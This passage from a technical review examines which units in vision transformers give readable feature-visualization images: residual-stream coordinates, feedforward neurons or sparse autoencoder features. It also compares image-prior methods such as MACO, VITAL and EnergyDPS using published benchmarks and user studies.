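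The feedforward neurons can be renumbered, but mixing them generally changes what the network computes, because GELU acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have the values (2, −2) before GELU. Applying GELU gives about (1.95, −0.05), and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.35). Rotating first gives (2.83, 0), which GELU turns into about (2.82, 0). No later matrix can correct this difference for all inputs.

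The output scores are privileged because training assigns each score to one class. The table below compares the number of privileged coordinates for each target.

| Target in ViT-B/16 | Numbers per token | Privileged basis in the computation? | Images of single coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 768 each | No, within a head | High-frequency patterns at all depths |
| Attention output | 768 | No | No separate result |
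| Input to attention | 768 | No | Partly readable in early layers, unreadable deeper |
| Feedforward neurons after GELU | 3,072 | Yes | Readable |
| Output scores | 1,000, from CLS only | Yes | Recognizable classes |

The wide layer of hidden units also has a privileged basis, so we can't tell from the ViT results alone whether its width or its basis makes the images readable. Both explanations may be partly right. Elhage and colleagues expect even stronger pressure to store overlapping features where there is no privileged basis.

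Neither explanation directly accounts for the high-frequency patterns. They may arise because a feature pointing in a random direction contributes only about 1/√768, or 3.6%, of its size to a typical coordinate of the stream. No single recognizable pattern could then raise that coordinate much, so the search may gain more from many fine details.

### Early layers, and coordinates that stand out

The patch embedding probably explains why early layers can give partly readable images even if the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Before the first block, coordinate i is the response of one 16 × 16 pixel filter to each patch, plus a constant that depends on position. As with the first-layer units of Erhan and colleagues, the image that maximizes it is the filter, repeated here over the patches. If the filters are smooth, this image looks like a definite pattern. A mixture of several smooth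 filters would too, so readable early images don't show that the axes are special.

Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Transformer Visualization*, made stronger claims about these filters. They multiplied each patch of a photograph by a filter, pixel by pixel, displayed the products as an image, and concluded that filter 714 responds to elephants and fishes and filter 732 to dogs and cats. But a photograph multiplied by a repeated filter keeps many of its outlines, so an elephant would remain visible whether or not the filter responded to elephants. For later layers, they averaged the displays using the attention weights and kept each coordinate separate. The network's value and output matrices mix the coordinates, so this method can't show what a coordinate in a deeper layer responds to.

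In trained language models, the axes of the residual stream are not quite arbitrary, although in theory they could be. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its stream. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. Kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common, was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

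They then tested whether the model needed its original axes. Rotating a trained model's weights barely changed its performance, using a version of layer normalization that treats all axes alike. Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers also did as well as the original. The researchers provisionally attributed the effect to the Adam optimizer, whose separate step sizes depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this by showing that the effect disappeared in a language model with 12 million parameters when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.

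Dosovitskiy and colleagues also used Adam to pretrain their ViTs, so some stream coordinates of a ViT may stand out as well, but a coordinate with extreme values need not represent anything recognizable. The derivations show only that single coordinates need not have a meaning, so some may have one.

A privileged basis doesn't guarantee readable neurons either. In the language models studied in *Softmax Linear Units*, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for only 35% of the ordinary feedforward neurons, even though a nonlinearity acts on each one. Features may still share neurons if the network benefits enough from the sharing.

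### Zhu and Cangelosi's choice of target

Zhu and Cangelosi found the intermediate images from ViT-B/16 harder to read than those from their convolutional networks. For the ViT, they maximized hidden dimensions from the model's list of hidden states. In common implementations, this list holds the tokens as they pass from one block to the next. If their implementation did the same, they were maximizing coordinates of the residual stream.

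The transformer images cover layers 1 to 5. The first two layers gave fine dots, lines and stripes that resemble fabric. Layers 3 and 4 gave more structured groupings, and layer 5 gave complex patterns that extended over the whole image. The images from the convolutional networks instead progressed from edges and textures to eyes, fur and parts of objects.

As with the class images, Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the difference to attention. They also suggest that larger models form more abstract features, since ViT-B/16 has 86 million parameters and MobileNet, their smallest network, has 4.2 million. The size explanation doesn't fit their own results very well, because ResNet50V2 has six times as many parameters as MobileNet, but they describe its channels as more clearly organized and closer to meaningful parts of objects.

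The choice of target could account for much of the difference. Zhu and Cangelosi compared convolutional channels with stream coordinates, the transformer's less favourable targets, and did not visualize feedforward neurons. ResNet50V2 is a useful comparison because it also has skip connections. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that ResNets, unlike transformers, apply nonlinearities either on the residual stream or whenever a layer reads from it. That makes individual channels special even though the network adds results to a running total, so skip connections alone probably don't make coordinates unreadable.

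Zhu and Cangelosi's result agrees with that of Ghiasi and colleagues on the attention inputs. Both groups had trouble getting readable images from stream coordinates, and because they used different methods, it is less likely that either method was the only cause. But without images of feedforward neurons made by the same method, Zhu and Cangelosi's comparison can't show that transformers as such learn less readable features than convolutional networks.

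### Separating width from basis

Changing the axes while keeping the number of coordinates fixed would separate the two explanations. Bau, Zhou and colleagues did this for a convolutional network in *Network Dissection* (2017) to test an earlier claim that single units are no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Their method counts how many different visual concepts from a labelled collection match the areas where some unit is active.

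The Network Dissection study applied a random rotation to the channels of the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. The rotated layer had the same number of coordinates and, according to the study, exactly the same power to discriminate between images, but it had 80% fewer unique concept detectors. The longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant loss of these detectors in both networks it examines.

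Width can't explain that loss. The result is good evidence that the axes of a convolutional layer are meaningful, as one would expect if the nonlinearity after each filter tends to align features with channels. It doesn't establish which part of a transformer block gives readable images, because the network was convolutional and the score came from matching labelled concepts rather than from synthesized images.

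In transformers, the closest evidence comes from *Softmax Linear Units*. Elhage and colleagues replaced the activation function of their language models with one that lets large values suppress small ones, and added a normalization step. In blinded experiments, the share of neurons for which people quickly found a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, with a smaller gain in the largest models. The number of neurons stayed the same, so width is not the only thing that matters. However, the basis was privileged both before and after the change, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that the new function hides some features while making others clearer.

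The 38 models studied by Ghiasi and colleagues include an informal test of width. The tiny version of DeiT, a ViT variant, has tokens of only 192 numbers, which its feedforward part expands to 768. It therefore has as many feedforward neurons as ViT-B/16 has stream coordinates, which should be too few for readable images if width is the explanation. Yet Ghiasi and colleagues include images from this model in the gallery they offer as evidence for their method. This counts somewhat against the width explanation, though a tiny model may also have fewer features to store, and nobody has scored the images.

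Two experiments on a ViT would be more decisive. The first is to apply a random rotation to the 3,072 feedforward activations and synthesize images for the rotated coordinates. These images should be about as readable as the original neurons' images if width is what matters, but most should be unreadable if the basis matters. The second is to train otherwise identical ViTs with feedforward parts of 768 and 3,072 neurons and have people rate the images without knowing which model they came from. A literature search found no experiment of either kind on a ViT, though one may exist.

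## Are learned directions better targets than single neurons?

A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately allows a neuron to have a single meaning but doesn't ensure it. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for meaningful directions, and treat each direction as a unit. Raters shown photographs and patches find these SAE features easier to interpret than a ViT's raw neurons. The evidence that the features' synthesized images are also more readable comes from one small test, which almost certainly used a convolutional network.

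### Why a feedforward neuron can have several meanings

Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a network encoding more features than it has dimensions, so that different concepts have to share the same activations. The crowding that Ghiasi and colleagues suspected in a token's 768 numbers can therefore also occur among a block's 3,072 feedforward neurons. This sharing does the network little harm as long as each patch contains only a few of the features.

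Suppose a layer had only two neurons but represented three features. Fur gives the activations (1, 0), a wheel gives (0, 1), and a clock face gives (0.71, 0.71). Neuron 1 fires for both fur and clocks, and neuron 2 for both wheels and clocks, so neither neuron has a single meaning. Each of the three directions stands for one feature, but the activations (0.71, 0.71) could come from a clock at full strength or from fur and a wheel together, each at 0.71. If most patches contain only one of these things, the clock is the better guess. A sparse autoencoder resolves the ambiguity in a similar way, because its training favors descriptions that use fewer features.

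### The sparse autoencoder

Let r be the vector of one token at a chosen point in the network, for example the residual stream after block 6. A TopK autoencoder, a widely used type, computes

c = TopK(W_enc(r − b)),

r̂ = W_dec c + b.

The encoder matrix W_enc gives one number per feature. TopK keeps the K largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per feature, and the reconstruction r̂ is the sum of the K selected columns, each multiplied by its feature's number, plus the constant vector b. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make ‖r − r̂‖² small over the tokens of many photographs, while the vision network stays fixed.

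In the example with two neurons, let K be 1 and let the encoder's rows be the three directions. A clock patch gives 0.71 for fur, 0.71 for the wheel and 1 for the clock, so TopK keeps only the clock. A fur patch gives 1 for fur, 0 for the wheel and 0.71 for the clock, so TopK keeps only fur.

A ViT-B/16 token has 768 numbers, so a tenfold expansion would give 7,680 features, of which one might keep 38 (0.5%) per token. The encoder and decoder would each have 7,680 × 768 weights, about 11.8 million in total. Each token would be described as a sum of 38 of the 7,680 directions, instead of as 768 numbers that are nearly all nonzero.

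SAE features also avoid the problem with the axes of the residual stream. If a rotation R turns r into Rr, an SAE can absorb it by using W_enc Rᵀ as its encoder, Rb as its constant and RW_dec as its decoder. The numbers before TopK are then

W_enc Rᵀ(Rr − Rb) = W_enc(r − b),

which is what they were before, and the reconstruction error has the same length. Two networks that differ only by a rotation therefore have equally good dictionaries with the same features, and these features give the same pictures.

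### Making an image for an SAE feature

Activation maximization needs only a number that depends on the image, so an SAE feature can replace a neuron as the target. The network processes the image up to the chosen layer, the encoder turns the resulting tokens into feature activations, and the target is the sum of feature j's activations over the patches. Backpropagation then carries the gradient through the encoder and the network to the pixels.

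TopK can block this gradient. A feature that TopK sets to zero stays at zero when the pixels change slightly, so its gradient is exactly zero. If feature j is outside the top 38 at every patch of the initial noise image, the search can't start. With 7,680 features and a random, independent selection at each of 196 patches, the chance that a given feature is active somewhere would be

1 − (1 − 38/7,680)¹⁹⁶ ≈ 62%.

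But patches of noise resemble each other and probably activate many of the same features, so the real chance may be much lower. If all patches activated the same 38 features, the chance would be 0.5%.

A simple solution is to maximize the feature's value before TopK. With eⱼ for row j of the encoder and rₚ(x) for the token at patch p of image x, the target becomes

Σₚ eⱼ · (rₚ(x) − b).

This always has a usable gradient, and it has the same form as the input to a feedforward neuron, so one could apply the ViT recipe of Ghiasi and colleagues unchanged. One should still check that the feature is among the top 38 in the finished image, because other features may have risen more.

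That check can't catch every misleading image. In the two-neuron example, a patch with both fur and a wheel at full strength gives (1, 1). The clock feature then has a value of 1.41, higher than for a clock, and TopK selects that feature. This matters little for photographs if such patches are rare, but the search can create one. The natural exemplars would reveal the mistake, which is another reason to show them beside the synthesized image.

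Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, avoids the blocked gradient by using an encoder without TopK. The encoder is purely linear, and a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations encourages sparsity during training. For a feature with activation φ(x), the image maximizes

φ(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x),

with padding, random shifts of 8 pixels, scaling and rotation at each step, much as in the standard recipe for convolutional networks. Flovik tested the approach on a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The image for a "golf ball" feature began as noise, developed circular shapes and ended with the dimpled texture of golf balls.

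This example is weak evidence about hidden units in a ViT. Flovik also trained an SAE on ViT-B/16, but checked its features with heatmaps over photographs, which show where a feature's activation comes from. In both networks, the SAE takes the last representation before the classifier as input, and in the ResNet, one feature usually dominates each class. The golf ball image is therefore close to an ordinary visualization of a class score, and such visualizations were already known to work.

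The linear encoder also loses much of the benefit of an SAE. Its outputs are weighted sums of the network's activations plus constants, so the number of outputs that can vary independently can't exceed the number of activations. In the two-neuron example, an output that rises for fur and doesn't respond to wheels must also rise for clocks. Separating all three features requires a nonlinear step such as TopK, which also blocks the gradient. Flovik's features can also be negative. If a feature represents a concept by a strongly negative value, one has to minimize the feature to see the concept.

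Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, synthesized images for the features of a dictionary with K = 64. Their score weights the highest value on a feature's activation map by 0.3 and the average of the map's positive values by 0.7. If they read the map after TopK, a feature that is inactive everywhere would give no gradient at first. This evidently didn't stop the search, since the method of Fel and colleagues, which fixes the magnitude of each wave, reached an average score of 16.5 on 100 features, about the same as the photographs that activate those features most. But those features had high activations, and the search may be harder to start for rarer ones.

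SAE features can also be shared across models, whereas a neuron in one network has no particular counterpart in another. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one dictionary for several vision models, with a separate encoder for each. One can then choose a feature and optimize one image per model to activate it. Because the models share the feature, differences between the images may show how each model represents it. If the set included a transformer and a convolutional network, this would compare them more directly than two unrelated sets of neuron images, though the models would still differ in how readily they yield readable images.

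### A blind comparison with photographs

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) is the largest comparison of neurons and SAE features in ViTs. It uses TopK autoencoders trained on the residual stream at each layer of three models: a ViT-B/16 trained on class labels, CLIP's ViT-B/16, and DINOv2 ViT-B/14, which was trained on images without labels or captions.

For the blind test, the researchers drew 640 visualizations per layer at random from SAE features and raw neurons. Raters judged whether each one was interpretable, answering "yes" (1 point), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) with a brief explanation. The raters were the researchers themselves and 16 students with no special knowledge of the field, who each spent about two hours on the task. Both groups rated the SAE features significantly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. Scores were generally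 higher in early and late layers than in the middle, where some features responded to things such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point. The paper plots the average scores by layer instead of listing them, and its description of the test doesn't specify which of the three models the visualizations came from.

The neurons in this test were probably a weak baseline. Since the autoencoders rewrite the residual stream, the "raw neurons" are presumably its 768 coordinates, the same targets that gave Ghiasi and colleagues poor images. If so, the result shows that learned directions are better than arbitrary axes, as expected from the argument about rotations, but not that they are better than feedforward neurons, the best hidden targets known for a ViT.

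The residual replacement study also compared the two kinds of unit without human judgement. It selected the most important units in each layer for a photograph's class and measured how much of the class score they could account for on their own. Averaged over different numbers of units, neurons accounted for 61% of the score in the supervised ViT, 43% in DINOv2 and 32% in CLIP. SAE features accounted for 94%, 85% and 82%. So the features also describe what the network does more compactly, although this comparison probably involves the same stream coordinates.

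Raters saw the photographs and individual patches that activated a unit most, together with class information. The researchers included patches because features in early layers often fire at only a few patches, sometimes just one, so viewers can learn little from a whole photograph. None of the visualizations were synthesized. The researchers considered optimized images but rejected them because earlier work had found them less effective than natural exemplars and less interpretable in ViTs.

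Some of the features they found would be difficult to show with the ViT recipe. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner is well aligned with the patch grid. The recipe shifts the image randomly, so a corner drawn in one place would rarely be aligned. Other features respond to a position in the image regardless of what it contains, so activation maximization would probably return a pattern that only looks meaningful.

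Photographs and patches can also mislead, because attention can make a feature activate at a patch that doesn't contain what activated it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, used attribution methods to trace the activations of CLIP features back to the patches that caused them. One feature seemed to respond to open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better description. When they inserted patches into images, the patches found by attribution restored a feature's activation more effectively than those where the feature was most active.

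The ratings in the residual replacement study measure whether people see a common pattern in the patches, not whether that pattern activates the feature. A rater who saw only open mouths might well have answered "yes". A synthesized image avoids this error because everything that activates the feature must be in the image, though the viewer still has to work out which parts matter.

### A pilot with synthesized images

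Zhou and colleagues compared 100 neurons with 100 SAE features, all chosen at random. They generated four images for each with EnergyDPS, their method for steering an image-generating diffusion model towards a high activation. The language model GPT-5.4 then rated how clearly each set of four images showed a common concept, from 1 (no visible concept) to 4 (very clear). A score above 2.5 (in practice, 3 or 4) counted as a success.

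| Unit | Number | Mean score (1–4) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100 | 2.24 | 28% |
| SAE features | 100 | 2.90 | 74% |

The success rates differ by 46 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 12 points for the random choice of units, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The reliability of GPT-5.4's ratings is a greater concern. In another part of the paper, four people rated EnergyDPS images of SAE features on the same scale. Their individual averages ranged from 2.31 to 3.57, and GPT-5.4's average was 2.90, which suggests that its scores for features are reasonable, but the paper reports no human ratings for the neurons. The 100 features in that test had been chosen for high activation. If the pilot reused them, as its identical score of 2.90 might suggest, the features had an advantage over neurons drawn without that condition.

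The pilot also almost certainly used a convolutional network, not a transformer. Zhou and colleagues call the network "DINOv3 ResNeXt Large", and ResNeXt is a family of convolutional networks. (They may have meant ConvNeXt, which is also convolutional.) They took activations from layer 20 of stage 2, as a 16 × 16 grid with 768 numbers at each position. A ViT-B/16 would produce a grid of that shape from their 256-pixel images, but it has only 12 blocks and no stages.

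The result therefore suggests that learned directions can be better targets than single neurons even in a convolutional network, where the channels are already fairly good targets. It can't show how large the advantage is in a ViT. The advantage may be larger there for residual stream coordinates and smaller for feedforward neurons, but neither this pilot nor the residual replacement study tested synthesized images of those units. A study could apply the same recipe to the feedforward neurons and SAE features of the same ViT blocks and have people rate the images blind.

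### What the dictionary adds and leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly. The residual replacement study accepted a dictionary if ‖r − r̂‖² was less than 15% of ‖r‖². At this limit, the length of the error vector is √0.15, or 39%, of the length of the activation vector. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained related models on the image encoders of two CLIP ViTs. These models predict the output of each feedforward part from sparse features of that layer and earlier ones. With 128 active features per token and a sixteenfold expansion, they typically explained 89% to 95% of the variance, averaged over the layers. The best version for ViT-B/32 explained at least 96% in the first and last layers but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9.

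Pictures of features can't show what is in the remainder (the reconstruction error), which can be relevant. In the residual replacement study, an earlier layer's reconstruction error was among the units found to activate a feature for the left side of objects.

Some features also die, which means that they stop being selected for any token. The cause is the same as for the blocked search: a feature outside the top K gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so training can't bring it back. The residual replacement study counters this with a second loss term. It asks the dead features to reconstruct the current error, ε = r − r̂, from up to 256 of them at a time. If ε̂ is their attempt, the full loss is

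‖r − r̂‖² + (1/32)‖ε − ε̂‖².

Feature visualization can be misleading for dead SAE features, which no photograph in the training set activates. Maximizing a dead feature's value before TopK still produces an image, possibly a convincing one. Anyone who publishes a gallery of SAE features should therefore first check how often each one is active.

The features also depend on how the SAE was trained. Flovik notes that different training runs may give different features, although suppressing a class's dominant feature had much the same effect across ten random starts. The residual replacement study cites Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Researchers also choose the number of features and the value of K, and deeper layers generally needed more features or a larger K to reach the same reconstruction error.

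Two groups that visualize neuron 500 in the same block of the same ViT are examining the same unit. But if each group trains its own SAE, feature 500 in one will be unrelated to feature 500 in the other, and some features may appear in only one of the dictionaries. A claim that a ViT has more features of some kind than a convolutional network would need to hold across several SAE training runs and dictionary sizes for both networks.

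## Do stronger constraints on the image give better pictures?

Visualizing SAE features requires an image prior as much as visualizing neurons does. Three recent methods constrain the image in new ways. MACO (2023) fixes the strength of every frequency, VITAL (2025) matches the activations that real photographs produce, and EnergyDPS (2026) draws its images from a diffusion model. In their developers' tests, people or other networks recognized more in the resulting pictures. However, a constraint learned from photographs can add content, so some of what a viewer sees may not come from the unit being visualized.

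### Fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues designed MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimization, after finding too much high-frequency energy in class images from a ViT. To rule this out, MACO writes the coefficient of each wave in polar form,

z = r · exp(iφ),

where the magnitude r is the wave's strength and the phase φ is its position. The method sets r once, to the average over a collection D of photographs such as ImageNet, and the search adjusts only the phases:

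r = E[|F(x)|] for x drawn from D,

φ* = arg max E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))))].

Here F is the Fourier transform and τ a random transformation, as before. The finished image is F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ*)).

Changing only the phases can still produce many different images, because the phases determine the outlines. An edge appears where many waves line up, and shifting the waves relative to one another destroys the edge without changing any wave's strength. Fel and colleagues cite psychophysical experiments showing that people are more sensitive to phase than to magnitude. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the norm of the image, since the norm depends only on the sum of their squares. MACO therefore extends the constraint that Erhan and colleagues used in 2009, from one fixed number for the whole image to one per wave.

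The procedure needs no penalty weight and only two kinds of random transformation:

```
r ← average of |F(photograph)| over the collection      computed once
φ ← random phases
G ← 0
for t = 1, ..., 256:
    x ← F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))
    y ← x + uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 for every pixel
    y ← random crop of y (on average 25% of the image), resized for the network
    G ← G + gradient of a(y) with respect to x
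    φ ← φ after one NAdam step up the gradient of a(y), learning rate 1
return F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ)) and G / 256
```

NAdam is a variant of Adam. The second output, G / 256, is the average of the pixel gradients and serves as a transparency map. Backpropagation already computes these gradients on its way to the phases, so they require no extra computation. The average is largest where changing the pixels had the most effect on the objective, and the display fades out the rest. The map is useful because MACO can't leave any part of the image blank unless the waves happen to cancel there.

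The random crops probably also cause the search to fill the image with copies of the same motif. At each step the network receives only part of the image, so the search does best if nearly every part activates the unit. *VITAL* criticizes MACO's pictures for such repetition.

### MACO against the Fourier recipe

Fel and colleagues compared the methods on 500 class images from each of three networks. Their plausibility distance measures how far an image is from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. They also computed the Fréchet distance to photographs and the share of images that other classifiers assigned to the intended class. The last column of the table averages their results for six classifiers.

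| Network | Plausibility distance (lower is better), MACO / Fourier | Fréchet distance (lower is better), MACO / Fourier | Recognized by other networks, MACO / Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1473 / 1815 | 230.68 / 250.25 | 81% / 40% |
| ViT | 1097 / 1817 | 241.68 / 257.81 | 64% / 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 1248 / 1837 | 312.66 / 318.15 | 91% / 38% |

MACO did better than the Fourier recipe on every measure. For the ViT, each of the six classifiers recognized more of MACO's images, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 84%, compared with 25% to 62% for the Fourier recipe. A third method, which optimized pixels directly with the same ten transformations as the Fourier recipe, had the worst plausibility distance on all three networks.

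However, the size of the gain depends on the measure. For ResNetV2, recognition by other networks rose from 38% to 91%, while the Fréchet distance hardly changed. By this distance, MACO's ResNetV2 images were also further from photographs than the ViT's Fourier images, even though other networks recognized the MACO images much more often. The Fréchet distance is therefore a poor guide to whether a picture shows the right thing.

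All of these scores, like the same paper's experiment with participants, cover only output units. Fel and colleagues show MACO images for channels in blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10 of FlexiViT but don't score them. *Plug-In Inversion* had already produced recognizable images from ViT class scores, so the benchmark can't establish that MACO makes a transformer's hidden units readable.

In the ablation on FlexiViT, MACO's results depend heavily on its two augmentations, cropping and noise. Starting from MACO without the transparency map, Fel and colleagues removed the cropping, which raised the class score from 5.05 to 8.18 and worsened the plausibility distance from 617.9 to 680.1. Removing the noise as well raised the score further and worsened the distance to 707.3. (The paper doesn't explain why these distances are much lower than in the main comparison.) Without either augmentation, MACO's Fréchet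 distance was slightly worse than that of the Fourier recipe without its transformations. Fixing the magnitudes therefore doesn't by itself bring the images closer to photographs, at least on this measure. It seems to help mainly in combination with cropping, since removing the crops alone raised the Fréchet distance from 208.1 to 299.2.

The constraint can also rule out the image that best shows what a unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to regular stripes of one width. The best image would put nearly all its energy into a few waves, but MACO has to give every wave its average strength in natural images. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images, especially if the network relies on a spurious pattern. In a comparison of architectures, MACO could therefore hide part of a real difference in how much two networks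 use fine detail.

### Matching the activations of real photographs

VITAL replaces activation maximization with a search for an image whose activations in the layers before a unit are similar to those of reference images. For a class score, the references are 50 random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 patches, each from a different photograph, that activate the unit most.

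The comparison treats each channel separately and ignores where in the image the values occur. Suppose a channel has four positions, and its values for the current image are (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4). For two reference photographs, the values in ascending order are (0, 0, 0.1, 3) and (0, 0.2, 0.3, 1). Averaging these rank by rank gives (0, 0.1, 0.2, 2). VITAL assigns these averages as targets by rank. The current image's largest value, 0.9, should become 2, the next largest should become 0.2, and so on. In the original order, the targets are (0.1, 2, 0, 0.2), and the mean squared error is about 0.32. This procedure, called sort matching, gives a usable gradient because the order stays fixed during each step while the values change.

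Sort matching penalizes repetition. If the motif appeared at all four positions with a value of 2 at each, an objective that sums over positions would reward it with a total of 8. In sort matching, the error would be about 2.7, because only one position should be that high. VITAL sums the errors over all channels and usually five layers, then adds small penalties on the image's total variation and norm.

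For hidden units, plain matching can also reproduce irrelevant background. For example, the reference patches for a unit that detects animals' ears may include grass, which would then appear in the image. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance before matching, so the image has to match A ⊙ R instead of A. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes the relevance R by starting from the target unit and distributing its activation backwards among the earlier activations that contributed to it. Grass that doesn't contribute to the ear unit has a relevance near zero, so it has little effect on the match.

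The choice of references also lets VITAL separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit. For example, one ResNet-50 channel responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies. *VITAL* clustered the channel's reference patches and matched each cluster separately, which gave one picture for each meaning.

### VITAL on transformers

*VITAL* includes tests on two Large ViTs, ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32, with three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It checks whether the visualized network assigns each image to the right class, and whether a separate CLIP model ranks that class in its top five. The comparison includes *Plug-In Inversion*, the source of the random colour changes in the ViT recipe.

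| Method | ViT-L/16: own network | ViT-L/16: CLIP, top five | ViT-L/32: own network | ViT-L/32: CLIP, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 25.3% | 5.1% | 17.0% | 28.1% |
| MACO | 44.3% | 10.6% | 24.9% | 37.2% |
| *Plug-In Inversion* | 100% | 32.7% | 100% | 67.4% |
| VITAL | 99.8% | 92.8% | 89.6% | 85.5% |
| Real photographs | – | 89.3% | – | 90.0% |

CLIP recognized VITAL's images far more often than those of the other methods. For ViT-L/16, it recognized them slightly more often than photographs that the network had classified correctly. VITAL also had the lowest Fréchet distance on both transformers, but this is less impressive because the method optimizes a similar kind of agreement with photographs.

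*Plug-In Inversion* did much better than MACO on both transformers. This supports the idea that random colour changes suit ViTs better than a fixed spectrum, at least for class scores.

The large lead over MACO may depend partly on the settings, however. In the same tests, ResNet-50 recognized only 29% of the MACO images made from it, whereas Fel and colleagues had found that other networks recognized 91% of those made from ResNetV2. The two groups used different image sizes, optimizers and versions of ResNet. VITAL's developers also tried MACO at 1,024 pixels and found those images easier to read by eye, but the automated scores fell further.

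The transformer results are also limited to class scores and don't use relevance weighting, which the researchers leave to future work with a version of relevance propagation made for attention. On ViT-L/32, they found that the scorpion and water snake classes weren't clearly represented and that a husky had an unrealistic structure. They attribute such lost detail to the matching loss, which is plausible because a loss that ignores position doesn't directly constrain where an ear goes.

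For hidden units, the paper has figures only for a convolutional network. Across 90 ResNet-50 units, VITAL's images activated each unit slightly more on average than the 50 photographs that activate it most. Images made with MACO or the Fourier recipe activated the units less than those photographs did, which is surprising because both methods try to maximize the activation. One possible reason is that the search optimized small, noisy crops, whereas the final measurement presumably used the whole image.

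### VITAL's user studies

The larger study had 58 participants and three parts. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well an image matched a class name, then how well an image of a hidden unit matched photographs that activate it. In the last part, they described an image in their own words without seeing its class name, and the researchers measured how close the description was in meaning to that name. VITAL did best in all three parts. Its median similarity in the last part was more than 0.2 above the other methods', and about 95% of the descriptions of its images scored near 0.5 or higher, compared with 0.25 for the others.

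The free descriptions are the most informative result, because participants had no label or photograph to guide them. The part on hidden units favours VITAL, which uses strongly activating patches to make its images. If participants judge the images by how closely they resemble such patches, an image that copies the patches well will score well whether or not it shows what causes the activation.

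In a second study, 42 people had to choose which of two partly covered photographs would activate a ResNet-50 unit more. For class scores, the share of correct answers was 100% with VITAL, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the Fourier recipe. For hidden units, the shares were 95.2%, 88.9% and 87.3%. The class percentages match 42, 39 and 38 correct answers out of 42, so the methods differ by only a few answers. Neither study shows how well people can interpret the hidden units of a ViT.

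### Sampling from a diffusion model

EnergyDPS goes further and uses a diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into a realistic image in many small steps. Zhou and colleagues begin with the question of which images a visualization should show. Write p(x) for the probability of an image among natural images and s(x) for the unit's activation. They look for a distribution q whose average activation is at least m and which otherwise stays as close to p as possible, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence E[log q(x)/p(x)] for images drawn from q. Setting the derivative of this constrained problem to zero gives

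log(q(x)/p(x)) = βs(x) + constant,

and therefore

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)).

The number β depends on m and controls the balance. Raising the activation by 1 makes up for a factor of exp(β) in rarity. Suppose that dog photographs have a total probability of 1% and give a unit an activation of 10, while a certain kind of noise has a probability of one in a billion and gives it an activation of 20. With β = 1, the dogs receive about 450 times as much weight as the noise. With β = 2, the noise receives about 48 times as much as the dogs. A natural prior can thus keep out unnatural images only if the guidance isn't too strong.

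Activation maximization with a penalty R(x) instead returns the image for which s(x) − λR(x) is largest, which is the most probable image under a density proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). Zhou and colleagues argue that in a high-dimensional space, the most probable point can be very untypical. Their example is Gaussian noise. If every pixel value is an independent standard normal number, the most probable image is a flat grey with every value zero, so its norm is 0. But a colour image 256 pixels square has d = 196,608 values, so the norm of a random sample is almost always close to √d, or about 443. The probability that it is less than half of this is at most exp(−9d/64), which is practically zero.

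By the same reasoning, an image that maximizes a unit's activation may show little of what usually activates it. For example, for one feature in the paper, images with moderate activation contained green surfaces and line markings, as on a tennis court, while those with the highest activation always contained a tennis ball.

An image can still be informative if it doesn't look like a typical natural image. For example, a first-layer unit's filter doesn't look like a photograph, but it describes the unit completely. Activation maximization shows what activates a unit most strongly, while sampling shows what kinds of natural image contain what the unit responds to.

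EnergyDPS draws its samples by guiding an existing diffusion model. At each step, the model uses the current noisy image xᵢ to predict the clean image x̂₀ that it might become. The vision network computes the unit's activation for this prediction. The method then takes the ordinary denoising step, with the result x′, and moves it towards higher activation:

xᵢ₋₁ = x′ + ζᵢβ · ∂s(x̂₀)/∂xᵢ,

where ζᵢ is a step size. This only approximates q. Exact sampling would require a correction that depends on how q looks at every level of noise, which nobody knows. In practice the method also switches the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a chosen cap. It needs no new training for each unit and takes 96 seconds per image on an H100 graphics card, compared with 48 seconds for the MACO baseline.

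### Guiding a generator with text

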